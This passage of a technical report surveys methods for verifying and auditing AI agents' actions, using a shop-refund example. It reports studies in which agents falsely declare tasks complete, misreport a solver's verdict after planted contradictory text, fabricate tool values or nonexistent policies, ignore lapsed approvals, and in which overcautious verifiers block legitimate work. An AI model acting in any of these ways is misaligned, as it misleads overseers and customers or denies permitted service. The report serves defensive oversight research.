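A gateway can also require evidence from others and disregard the agent's reasons. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) models this approach on institutions such as pharmacies, which require a valid licence and prescription before dispensing a controlled drug but don't examine the doctor's reasoning.

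In this design, the agent declares the action it wants to take, and a central hub returns a random identifier and a list of the facts the hub needs. The agent collects each fact from a separate authority, which signs it together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent then delivers the signed facts to the hub, which checks the signatures and applies a fixed policy. The agent can't forge a fact because it doesn't have the signing keys, and it can't reuse one from another order because the identifier wouldn't match.

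For order 1107, the carrier would sign the delivery date, and the approval system would sign a statement that no approval exists. The hub would refuse the payment but would have no record that the agent had treated $240 as below the limit. The two methods work well together because the agent's claims can be tested against the signed facts.

A signature proves who supplied a fact, but not that the fact is true. Salfeld-Nebgen also points out that the hub can't determine whether the declared action is what the user wanted. An agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each have the required documentation. The design is a proof of concept, with worked examples from software deployment and prescribing.

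### Certificates that keep assumptions

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a certificate that follows an action from request to outcome, whatever software the agent runs on. It has five checkpoints:

1. Decide whether the action is admissible.
2. Open a certificate for it.
3. Record what the agent or its software assumed.
4. Wait for approval if the policy requires it.
5. Record the outcome.

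The third checkpoint would preserve a mistaken belief about the approval limit. The certificate also records whether the approval step could have stopped the action. It could not have stopped a payment if the software imported the supervisor's approval after the money was sent.

The name comes from *proof-carrying code*, a 1990s method in which a program carries a mathematical proof of its safety. Wang's system uses a weaker "proof", a bundle of evidence that a program can use to recompute the decision and look for changes in the policy, the risk result or the stored data.

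The system chose the expected route in all 96 test runs, compared with 58.3% for fixed rules and 37.5% for a single risk score. The runs came from 24 templates, each repeated on four types of software. Accuracy fell to 87.5% when the system ignored where an action's effects would go, such as to a public site or a personal account. As with Zhu and Wang's verifier, the perfect score is hard to interpret because Wang keeps the scenarios and thresholds private. The certificates contained only 51.6% of the receipts expected from the agents' software, which is a more informative result. Some of that software reported events only after they had happened.

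### A right action with the wrong authority

An agent can make the right payment but cite a rule that doesn't apply. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested for this with MATRIX, a system that tracks which rules and facts each decision depends on. A small language model, Phi-4, searched company records that included drafts, expired waivers and policies from other departments, then chose an action and cited the authority for it.

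With ordinary document search, the model chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that didn't govern the case. All six came from two scenarios in which no governing record existed. One was a harmless change to an internal tool's theme, for which the model cited a standard on public branding. There were no false citations when a separate step to judge which records applied ran only if the model signalled a need for it. There were two when that step was mandatory.

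All of those runs would have received full marks on an outcome test, as would a valid $150 refund for which the agent cited last year's Christmas policy. The shop could catch the outdated citation by comparing the cited rule with the list of rules in force for that order, as Zhu and Wang's verifier does.

MATRIX also requires evidence for an agent's claim that it has finished. In a test on approving a new supplier, one of six tasks lacked its required evidence. The agent still declared the work complete in all three runs, even after reviewing its own plan. MATRIX kept the task open until valid evidence arrived. For order 1107, "refund sent" would count only as a claim until the bank confirmed the payment.

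MATRIX also uses its links between facts and decisions to identify which tasks to repeat when something changes. After a privacy rule was amended, it repeated only the three affected tasks across three runs, while a system without the links repeated all 18. If a carrier corrected the delivery date on order 1107, such links would identify the refund that relied on that date.

In one experiment, Salas wrote a rule for deciding whether a case file was complete. The rule worked perfectly on Salas's own cases, but when applied to 30 synthetic files prepared separately from the rule, it blocked all seven complete files along with the 23 incomplete ones. A verifier tested only on scenarios its designers wrote could fail in the same way.

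### When the agent misreports the verdict

Even if the verifier correctly denies the refund, the agent could still tell the customer "your refund has been approved", or write that in the record. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call the step of turning a formal result into a sentence *narration*, and studied how often it goes wrong.

Researchers gave five small open-weight models the result of a logic problem, which a solver had decided and a separate program had confirmed. The models only had to report it. Without interference, four of them always did so correctly and the fifth reversed the answer in 4 of 240 cases. The researchers then planted text that contradicted the result in the problem or in a note beside it, and the models gave the wrong conclusion in 61% of cases. A prompt that warned them not to trust such text cut this to 14%, but an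 attacker who anticipated the warning raised it to as much as 43%.

In about half of the failures, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then stated the opposite conclusion. At the shop, the equivalent would be "the check returned deny, so your refund is on its way". A monitor that compares only the quoted verdict with the real one would miss this error. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor has to compare the final conclusion with the verdict to catch every reversal without false alarms.

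A program able to do that already has the right conclusion and could print it, which is what the researchers recommend. The shop's software should copy the verdict into the decision record and fill in a fixed message for the customer, leaving the agent to write only the parts that don't depend on the outcome. Larger models, which the study didn't include, may resist planted text better. But a refund agent reads messages from customers who want a particular answer, so the shop has little reason to take the risk.

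### Wrong and stale facts

All these checks depend on correct facts, and the first difficulty is choosing the source. *Veritas* (2026), on generating verifiers for agent tasks, gives an example in which an agent must verify a customer's identity. The researchers took a correct run and deleted the step that logged the verification. One verifier still passed the run because the customer had given a date of birth in the chat. The verifier built with Veritas looked for the database entry, found none and failed the run. The rule is that a verifier can't use the conversation to override the database when the database can settle the matter. At the shop, a chat message saying "my supervisor said yes" should never count as an approval.

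The source may also return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. In 14.1% of cases, the model either stated a value the tool had not supplied or attributed the failure to a policy or limitation that didn't exist. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. Adding one sentence that made the model state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded reduced the overall rate to 0.87%.

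A verifier that queries the approval system directly does not rely on anything the agent made up, but it may get the same blank reply the agent got. It has to treat that blank as unknown.

Even an accurate reply from a tool can mislead if it leaves something out. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), tools returned results without disclosures that affected what the results meant. Agents drew conclusions that were too strong, and AI verifiers that saw the same replies accepted those conclusions. The verifiers reversed most of their judgments when they were given the missing disclosures.

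The intent certificate needs particular care because it must be derived from the user's request. If a model reads "please sort out my refund" and writes a limit of $500, a claim of $480 will pass the bound test, though the user gave no limit. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) reports 198 trials of such certificates on the OpenPort software. None ended in a completed unsafe action, but in 40 the system accepted a draft that didn't fit the user's intent. Setting exact bounds remains the main unsolved problem for this design.

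#### Facts that change before the payment

A fact can be correct when the verifier reads it and wrong a second later. The simplest protection is a version number that goes up with every change to an order. If the number has changed since the check, the payment stops. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) used database operations such as restarting jobs and granting access to compare this method with one that rereads the specific conditions an action depends on when the change is written.

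When a change made no difference to an action's safety, the version check still blocked the action 80% of the time. Checking the conditions blocked none of these actions and stopped every unsafe action that the conditions covered, but it missed all five hazards the researchers had left out of the conditions. At the shop, a version check would stop a refund because the customer had updated a phone number. A check of the four firm conditions in REF-7 would allow that refund, but it would also allow one on an order whose charge the bank had just reversed, since REF-7 doesn't mention reversed charges.

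The hashes in Zhu and Wang's explanation object work like version numbers. If the shop corrected a spelling mistake in REF-7, the policy hash would change and the verifier would deny any explanation that cited the old hash.

The software should store the version number instead of relying on the agent to supply it. When Zheng and colleagues took the number from the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because models sometimes wrote a number they had not been shown. No decisions led to unsafe changes when the software stored the number itself.

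#### True facts that don't belong together

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an error that can occur even when every fact is current. Suppose a supervisor approves the $240 refund, and the customer then changes the order. A second supervisor approves the refund for the changed order but withdraws the approval a minute later. A program that checks each field separately will find one approval that is still in force (the first) and one that refers to the current order (the second). Both checks pass, although no approval in force covers the current order.

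The program mistakenly tests whether each field has some approval that satisfies it, when it should test whether a single approval satisfies every field. In Santos-Grueiro's design, each fact carries the identifier of the approval it belongs to, and the gateway rejects any combination of facts from different approvals.

The same study shows why the final check can't be left to the agent. Five models had the authorisation rule in their instructions. When an approval lapsed without notice, all five usually completed the action anyway, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

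### Claims with no authoritative source

Some claims have no database entry to check them against. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) sorts an agent's claims by where they come from, using categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy concerned with sources of knowledge. The software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call, and a checker tests the claims against the receipts. The table applies the main categories to order 1107.

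| Claim | Origin | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| "The order arrived 22 days ago" | Direct tool output | Compare it with the receipt |
| "There is no approval on file" | Absence | Confirm that the search returned nothing |
| "The carrier's website reports delays" | Outside source | Confirm that the agent opened the page |
| "The customer is upset about the delay" | Inference | Confirm that the messages it relies on exist |
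| "A refund is the fair outcome" | None | Mark it as ungrounded |

In tests with planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. The checks lower in the table are weaker. For example, the customer's messages may exist but show no sign of anger, and a search may return nothing because it was for the wrong order.

Breaking a reason into small parts puts less of it in the last two rows. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) examined an agent that built a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) and explained each decision. Its explanations of whole summaries were wrong about two thirds of the time, mostly because they claimed the work still held up after some of its evidence had been removed. Its explanations of single sentences were much more reliable. "Refund in line with policy" should likewise be split into separate claims about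 the window, the amount, the card and the customer's consent.

The remaining claims need interpretation. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests claims mechanically where it can, such as whether the agent called a given tool, and sends the rest to a separate checker that judges whether the evidence supports them. If there is no source to check a claim against, the shop can create one, for example by having a named manager record each goodwill exception.

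The verifier cannot check the agent's motive in this way, because no system at the shop records it. It would therefore allow the $150 refund that the agent paid to avoid a bad review.

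## Using a language model to check compliance with a written policy

REF-7 requires the customer to confirm the refund amount, but none of the refund tool's inputs shows whether they did. Without a confirmation button, the only evidence is in the chat. When there are thousands of refunds to check, another language model will usually read the chats.

### A customer who writes "sounds fine"

Suppose the customer on order 1107 wrote "sounds fine" just before the payment. What that confirms depends on the agent's previous message.

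| The agent's previous message | Does "sounds fine" confirm a $240 refund? |
|---|---|
| Proposed refunding $240 to the original card and asked whether to go ahead | Yes |
| Promised to look into a refund, without an amount | No |
| Proposed a refund of $260 | No, the customer agreed to a different amount |
| Offered either a $240 refund or a replacement | Unclear, so the agent should ask again |

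The tool call is identical in all four cases, so a program that checks only the call must return the same result each time. Searching the chat for words like "yes" doesn't help much, because it would miss the valid confirmation in the first row and accept "yes, but I'd prefer a replacement".

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, express this limit mathematically. Let A be the proposed call, H everything that happened before it, and p the probability that the call complies, given both. A guard that sees only A gives the call a score between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared distance from the truth (1 if the call complies, 0 if it doesn't). Its lowest possible average error is

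E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The left term is the uncertainty that remains even for a guard that reads everything, and the right term is the error added by ignoring the history. If half of all identical $240 calls follow a clear confirmation and half follow none, a guard that sees only the call can do no better than score every call 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25, while a guard that reads the chat correctly has an error of zero.

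Kang and colleagues also classified the 43 requirements in a simulated airline's policy. A program could check 14 of them from the tool call alone. They said such a program could not check the other 29, but according to their catalogue, 10 of those need only a database lookup. The other 19 depend at least partly on what the customer or the agent said.

### PolicyGuard step by step

Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuard for rules of this kind. It is a second language model that sits between the agent and its tools. Before it can run, a model prepares checklists from the written policy:

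1. It sorts the agent's tools into those that change something, such as booking a flight, and those that only read data.
2. It writes a checklist for each tool that changes something. Some items require a lookup. Others require something in the conversation, such as the customer's agreement after seeing a full summary.
3. It writes a list of general rules for people to review.
4. In a final pass, it compares the checklists with the policy and corrects them.

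PolicyGuard then works as follows during a conversation:

1. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the software intercepts it. Calls that only read data go straight through.
2. The verifier receives the call, the checklist, the original policy and the conversation, including the tools' replies.
3. It marks each checklist item "met" or "not met".
4. It passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent in one to three sentences what is missing and what to do next.

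If the agent had proposed refunding $240 to the original card on order 1107, the verifier should mark the window, the payment method and the confirmation as met and the approval as not met. It would then block the refund and direct the agent to a supervisor. Only the confirmation really needs a language model. The shop should check the other three conditions with ordinary code that applies the formula for REF-7, which gives more certain results and takes almost no compute.

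Kang and colleagues compared the checklists with the airline's policy by hand and found mistakes. Of the policy's 43 requirements, 34 appeared exactly, eight appeared in part and one was missing. Two of the 48 checklist items had no basis in the policy, and one number was wrong (three free bags instead of four). The verifier therefore treats the checklist as a guide and the original policy as the authority. In a test without the policy text, where every unmet item led to a block, the share of blocked calls rose from 44.1% to 60.1%.

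### Results on the airline tasks

τ²-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks mentioned earlier, uses a language model to play the customer. Its airline section has 50 tasks. In 24 of them the customer wants something the policy forbids, and in the other 26 the agent should make a change after completing the required steps. A run succeeds if the final database is correct and the conversation meets the task's other conditions.

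PASS^4 is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all four runs. It suits policy compliance because a shop can't accept an agent that respects its approval limit only most of the time.

The table compares PolicyGuard to ToolGuard, which checks calls with Python code generated from the policy, and to using no verifier. The PolicyGuard verifier was always the same model as the agent.

| Agent | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
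|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Almost all of PolicyGuard's improvement came from stopping wrong actions, and it did little to make the agents carry out the right ones reliably. With it, each agent succeeded in all four runs of all 24 tasks that called for a refusal. Of the 26 tasks that called for a change, the number completed in all four runs stayed at five for GPT 5.4 and six for Gemini, and rose from 13 to 15 for Sonnet.

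ToolGuard blocked between 71% and 79% of attempted changes, many of them legitimate. For Sonnet, the number of change tasks completed successfully four times fell from 13 to five. ToolGuard's fixed error messages also led agents to retry with different inputs instead of supplying what was missing. In these tests, ToolGuard's code couldn't read the conversation. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, describes ToolGuard as able to use the conversation history, so a version with that access might do better.

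#### Without the conversation

Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation mattered by removing everything the customer and the agent had said from the verifier's input. They kept the policy, the tool calls and the tools' replies. This version of the verifier, which had no checklist, passed none of the 104 runs in which the agent should have made a change. With the conversation restored, the agent succeeded in 26% of those runs.

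On the refusal tasks, removing the conversation raised the success rate from 95.8% to 99.0% of runs. Without evidence of consent, a verifier blocks nearly everything, which is correct when the customer asks for something forbidden. A shop that tested its verifier only on forbidden refunds would not discover that it also blocks permitted ones.

#### Small samples

Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so Sonnet's gain of six points amounts to only three tasks. After four more runs of each Sonnet version, the average success rate was 4 points higher with PolicyGuard, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. The 95% confidence interval for GPT 5.4's gain of 12 points runs from 2 to 24, and the interval for Gemini's gain runs from 0 to 26. Across all three agents together, the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the small gain on tasks that required a change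 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56).

PolicyGuard made almost no difference in the benchmark's other two sections, where Kang and colleagues tested only GPT 5.4. PASS^4 rose from 59.6% to 60.5% on retail tasks and from 19.3% to 20.2% on telecom tasks, a gain of one task in each.

All these agents date from March 2026 or earlier. Stronger models would probably break fewer rules unaided, so a verifier would have less to catch. Consistent with this, the weakest agent, GPT 5.4-mini, gained the most in the airline tests, improving from 20% to 36%. With the three larger agents, PolicyGuard added 13 to 45 seconds to the average conversation and cost less than two cents.

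### Guiding the whole procedure

A check just before the payment comes too late for some mistakes. If the agent has already promised the customer $240, blocking the refund doesn't take back the promise. PolicyGuard doesn't check what the agent tells the customer.

PolicyGuide, the researchers' later system, covers more of the conversation. A language model first turns the policy into a graph with a node for each step and links to the steps that may follow. The verifier runs after each customer message, before the agent replies. It moves through the graph from the last recorded position, stops at the first step without evidence of completion, and gives the agent that step to do next. Ordinary code stores the position, so keeping track of it doesn't depend on the model's memory. For order 1107, the graph could put the supervisor's approval before any promise to the customer.

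| Section (GPT 5.4, PASS^4) | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Only the telecom result is clearly better than PolicyGuard's. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the policies. In the telecom policy, 27 of the 50 requirements put steps in a fixed order, compared with 2 of 43 in the airline policy and 1 of 28 in the retail policy. Many telecom repairs also take place on the customer's phone, so there may be no tool call for PolicyGuard to intercept.

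REF-7 resembles the retail policy because most of its conditions can be checked in any order before the payment. The shop would probably gain little from PolicyGuide, which cost $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation in model fees and made conversations more than five times as long.

PolicyGuide also does not reliably stop unauthorised changes, because it blocks only the first one after each customer message, to avoid trapping the agent in a loop. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat a blocked change, the repeat went through every time. A shop that used PolicyGuide for refunds would still need a gateway that keeps blocking the payment until the refund conditions are met.

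### Near misses

A *near miss* is a permitted outcome that an agent reaches while skipping a required check. Suppose the agent refunds $150 without looking up the delivery date, and the order happens to have arrived 22 days ago. The refund complies with REF-7 and would pass a test of the final database, but the agent would also have issued it on day 45.

Kang and colleagues measured the share of changes that lacked a required lookup. In the PolicyGuard study, the rate on airline tasks that required a change fell from 14.7% to 4.2% for Sonnet, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT 5.4. In the PolicyGuide study, they counted only successful runs, and the rate was 25.4% with no verifier, 32.5% with PolicyGuard, and 15.6%, the lowest, with PolicyGuide. The two studies cover different sets of runs, so their figures don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to think that PolicyGuard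 prevents near misses by GPT 5.4.

A count of missing lookups says nothing about the order of steps or about missing consent. For the telecom tasks, two of the researchers therefore wrote rules for the whole procedure and applied them to 160 runs of each system:

| System | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

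Even with PolicyGuide, 52 runs reached the correct outcome by an incorrect procedure. Many of the shop's own near misses would be visible in a decision record, because it includes the source and time of each fact. For example, a reviewer could see that a refund was paid without a delivery lookup beforehand, even if the date in the record was correct.

### Verifiers trained for the task

PolicyGuard relies on general-purpose models with written instructions. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models to do the checking. They ran an agent five times on each of 500 retail tasks, and a group of language models labelled every action as valid or faulty and wrote a critique explaining why. The critiques covered three types of fault: inventing information, breaking a rule and using the wrong tool. The labelling models were given the correct solution where one was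 available, but the critic trained on their labels receives only the information the agent had at that step, because that is all it will have when in use.

Saeidi and colleagues also gave this job to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, with instructions but no special training. Of all the actions it judged, 46.8% were valid but wrongly flagged and 24.0% were valid and left alone, so it objected to about two thirds of the valid actions. The trained critics with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged 13.6% and 11.4% of all actions, respectively.

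These false alarms made the agent worse. Its average PASS^4 was 11.5% with no critic, 6.0% with GPT-4.1 as critic and 19.5% with the larger trained critic. The trained critics improved consistency more than average performance, since the success rate in single runs stayed close to 31% with either of them. The agent was weak by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that an overcautious critic can be worse than none.

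*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to return a separate verdict for each rule on a list. The verdicts show which rule was broken, and because the list can change with every request, a shop could edit its policy without retraining the model. AdaGuard judges what users write, not what agents do, so the shop would have to test it on refunds before relying on it.

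AdaGuard can write out its reasoning for every rule, for none, or only for those it predicts will be difficult. Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored it with F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms. On synthetic policies it had not seen in training, it scored 86.6% without reasoning and 88.2% with reasoning on every rule. Reasoning only on the difficult rules also scored 88.2% and reduced the average output on the tests from 1,069 tokens to 669.

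Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it, but overturned a correct one in about 17%. The shop should therefore not treat a verifier's written explanation as evidence that its verdict is right, and the same caution applies to the agent's own rationale.

### Agents that check themselves

An agent can also check its own actions. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent reads the applicable rules before every consequential action and writes out whether the action complies. The agent then proceeds, corrects the action or refers it to a person. The rules have four layers, which cover all agents, one workflow, one agent and temporary situations such as an audit.

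Bandara and colleagues tested this on a supply-chain system with four scenarios, each repeated ten times in different words. The agent decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs, and each check took an average of 0.65 seconds. In one scenario, which closely resembles order 1107, orders above $10,000 needed human approval and the agent was about to submit one for $45,000. It made the wrong decision in one of that scenario's ten runs. The researchers report that all 19 referrals to a person were justified, but the scenarios called for 20. In both wrong decisions, the agent had found the right rules but drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

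Bandara and colleagues argue that agents follow rules more reliably when they reason about them than when an outside system enforces them, by analogy with employees who have internalised their company's values. They didn't compare their design with an external check. Kang and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind by returning each proposed change to GPT 5.4 for review, with the same policy and checklist that PolicyGuard used. PASS^4 rose from 46% to 50% with this review, compared with 58% for the separate verifier. The two methods differed by four tasks, and the comparison covered one model.

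The PolicyGuide tests support the same conclusion. On a set of 19 telecom tasks that required a change, putting the graph in the agent's instructions left PASS^4 at 5.3%, the same as with no graph. With the external verifier, it was 68.4%. Self-checking adds little enough overhead to be worth including, but an agent that only has instructions to check itself can skip the check. A gateway can enforce the check by refusing any payment that arrives without a verdict.

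### Errors by the verifier

**False blocks.** In one PolicyGuard run, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead". The Gemini verifier rejected this because it wasn't the single word "yes". The agent succeeded in one of four runs on that task with the verifier, and in all four without one. A verifier this literal would also reject "sounds fine" after a clear proposal of $240. The shop can reduce the risk by adding examples of valid and invalid confirmations to REF-7.

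**Missed violations.** Kang and colleagues found two invalid calls that PolicyGuard had allowed in the refusal tasks. In one, the Sonnet verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a $192 charge, but the booking system rejected the payment for insufficient funds. In the other, the Gemini verifier accepted a flight that didn't exist on the requested date. The booking system stopped both calls, so neither lowered PolicyGuard's score. A payment service probably wouldn't stop a $240 refund that lacked the supervisor's approval required by REF-7, since it would have no reason to check for that approval.

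**Inconsistency.** A verifier that depends on a language model may give different verdicts on the same case. Replaying a decision therefore reveals less than it would with a policy engine, so the decision record should include the original verdict. A fallible verifier can still make an agent more consistent. With PolicyGuard, Gemini's success rate in single runs stayed at about 70%, but its PASS^4 rose from 48% to 60%.

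In both missed violations, the agent and verifier were the same model, and the verifier accepted a false claim by the agent. A model that makes a mistake when acting may well accept the same mistake when checking. This is hard to confirm from the PolicyGuard tests, because none paired an agent with a verifier from another company. The only substitute verifier was the smaller GPT 5.4-mini, which lowered GPT 5.4's PASS^4 from 58% to 52%. Using a different model as the verifier is a reasonable precaution, but these tests did not measure its benefit.

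### Which inputs to trust

The verifier missed the two violations because it accepted the agent's statement of a fact without checking it. Language models used as judges generally have this weakness. According to *Gaming the Judge* (2026), they can base their verdicts on an agent's account even when the visible evidence contradicts it. A verifier should therefore take facts such as the delivery date and the approval only from systems the agent can't alter.

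A customer's messages are good evidence only of what the customer wants. PolicyGuide's instructions accept consent from the customer's own words but facts only from tool results. PolicyGuard has a similar rule. In one test of it, simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had already approved their request. The agent's PASS^4 on the refusal tasks fell from 100% to 87.5% with PolicyGuard and stayed at 75% without a verifier.

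The verifier should see the agent's messages to the customer, because a reply like "sounds fine" can't be interpreted without them. It should read them as a record of what the customer saw, without assuming that they are true. To decide whether the customer agreed in order 1107, the verifier needs the message that proposed $240, the customer's reply, and the amount in the tool call, but not the agent's stated reason. Both messages should come from the chat system's own log.

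## Showing that the records are complete and unaltered

Every check described so far relies on logs, including the chat log that shows whether the customer agreed to $240. Someone with access to that log could change the amount to $190 or delete the entry, and an agent might never write the entry. Cryptography makes changes to existing entries easy to detect, but it can't show that an entry was never written. To find missing entries, the shop needs a second log that the agent doesn't control.

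### A chain of three refunds

A hash, the short fingerprint that Faramesh and similar systems store, changes completely if anyone changes the underlying data. In practice, nobody can construct different data with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, xᵢ is the content of entry i and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Suppose the refund agent paid three refunds on the morning of 14 October. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long.

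| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:15, order 1102, $60 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:42, order 1107, $240 | 7c1e | a93f |
| 3 | 11:05, order 1111, $85 | a93f | 20d8 |

To verify the log, a program recomputes the hash of each entry and compares it with the one stored in the next entry. If someone changes $240 to $190 in entry 2, that entry's hash changes from a93f to, say, 5b07. Entry 3 still contains a93f, so the check fails. Deleting entry 2 also makes the check fail, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e.

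An editor who understands the chain can repair it by writing 5b07 into entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash from 20d8 to e6c4. In a longer log, the editor would update every later entry in the same way, which takes a computer moments. The rewritten chain is consistent, so only someone who had kept the old final hash could detect the change.

A *digital signature* makes such repairs harder. The log's writer signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the secret key can't sign altered entries, but whoever holds it can rewrite the whole morning's entries and sign them again.

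An outside *checkpoint* also protects against tampering by the keyholder. If the shop sends the hash 20d8 to its auditor at 11:06, no altered version of the three entries will match it. The table is based on this checkpoint.

| What happens to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain with signatures | Signed chain with checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits entry 2 and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
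| An outsider edits entry 2 and repairs the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The keyholder edits entry 2, repairs the chain and signs again | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Someone deletes entry 3, the last one | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The agent never logs order 1107 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In the last case, the entry for order 1111 comes straight after the one for order 1102 and contains the hash 7c1e. Every hash and signature is correct. The checkpoint is also correct, because the shop computed it from a log that already lacked the entry.

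### Disposable keys and hash trees

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a machine that an attacker might take over. They wanted to stop the attacker from reading earlier log entries, or altering them without detection. An earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the example of an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts its bank. The method works as follows:

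1. The machine and a trusted computer share a starting key, A₀.
2. For each entry j, the machine encrypts the data and extends a hash chain.
3. It uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute a code that authenticates the chain up to that point.
4. It replaces the key with a hash of it, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and destroys the old key.

An attacker who seizes the machine after entry t finds only the key Aₜ₊₁. Because the hash can't be reversed, the attacker can't recover earlier keys and forge the codes on earlier entries. The trusted computer has A₀, so it can recompute every key and check every code.

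Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the machine controls everything it writes afterward. They also say that cryptography can expose a deletion but can't prevent it, and that preventing one requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They note that a machine with a fast and reliable connection can instead send each entry to the trusted computer as it writes it. A shop's refund agent normally has such a connection, so this simpler approach should suit it better.

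The wallet is assumed to be trustworthy until someone attacks it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes instead that the log's keeper might cheat from the start. The keeper must publish a signed summary after every new event, and auditors require proof that the log still matches those summaries.

They used a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs to keep the proofs short. If the shop adds a fourth refund, and h₁ to h₄ are now the hashes of the four entries' contents, the tree is:

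h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that the $240 refund is in the log, the keeper supplies that entry with h₁ and h₃₄. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₂, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, combines that with h₃₄, and compares the result with the root, which is the published summary. Doubling the size of the log adds only one more hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed a 3 KB proof, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

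A dishonest keeper could rewrite the log and publish a new root for it. The auditor can catch this by asking for an *incremental proof* that the new root covers the same earlier entries as the old one. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log held three refunds, H(h₁₂, H(h₃, empty)). The keeper supplies h₁₂, h₃ and h₄, and the auditor recomputes both the old root and the new one. If both match the published values, the first three entries have not changed.

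These proofs help only if someone asks for them, because a keeper who knows that nobody will audit an entry can alter it without being caught. The auditors also have to compare the roots they receive, or the keeper could show each of them a different history. The proofs cover an event only after it enters the log, so they don't cover a refund that the agent never logged.

### A draft log format for agents

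*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) applies these methods to agents. It is a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Individuals can post such drafts, and this one is not a standard.

Each session starts with an opening record, continues as a hash chain and should end with a closing record. The closing record contains a single hash that covers the whole session, and the shop can store that hash elsewhere as a checkpoint. Signatures are optional.

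A revision from August 2026 distinguishes between *self-recording*, where the agent writes its own log, and *independent recording*, where a separate component such as a gateway writes it. Sharif allows self-recording for agents with no verified identity or only a self-issued one, and recommends declaring this in the opening record. The draft recommends independent recording for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified. The component that writes the log should sign it with its own key.

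Sharif argues that an independent component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This is too optimistic if the shop runs the gateway, because the shop may want to hide unapproved refunds from an auditor. A gateway also can't record payments that bypass it.

The revision also requires each record to show whether the component wrote it before, during or after the action. A gateway that refuses an action must log the refusal before the action could have run. An entry about order 1107 written after the payment could show what happened, but not that any check came before the payment.

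To protect privacy, the format stores only hashes of a tool's inputs and of the agent's reasoning. As with Faramesh, the shop has to keep the originals elsewhere, and an auditor can confirm they are genuine by checking them against the hashes. When the shop has to erase a customer's data, it replaces the record with a placeholder that keeps the original hash, so the chain still verifies. A dishonest shop could remove an awkward record the same way, so an auditor should ask to see the erasure request behind each placeholder.

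### The cost of protected logs

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) grade a log's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They argue that even the highest level is practical. A gateway called Aegis checks each tool call against policy and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so a customer would not notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

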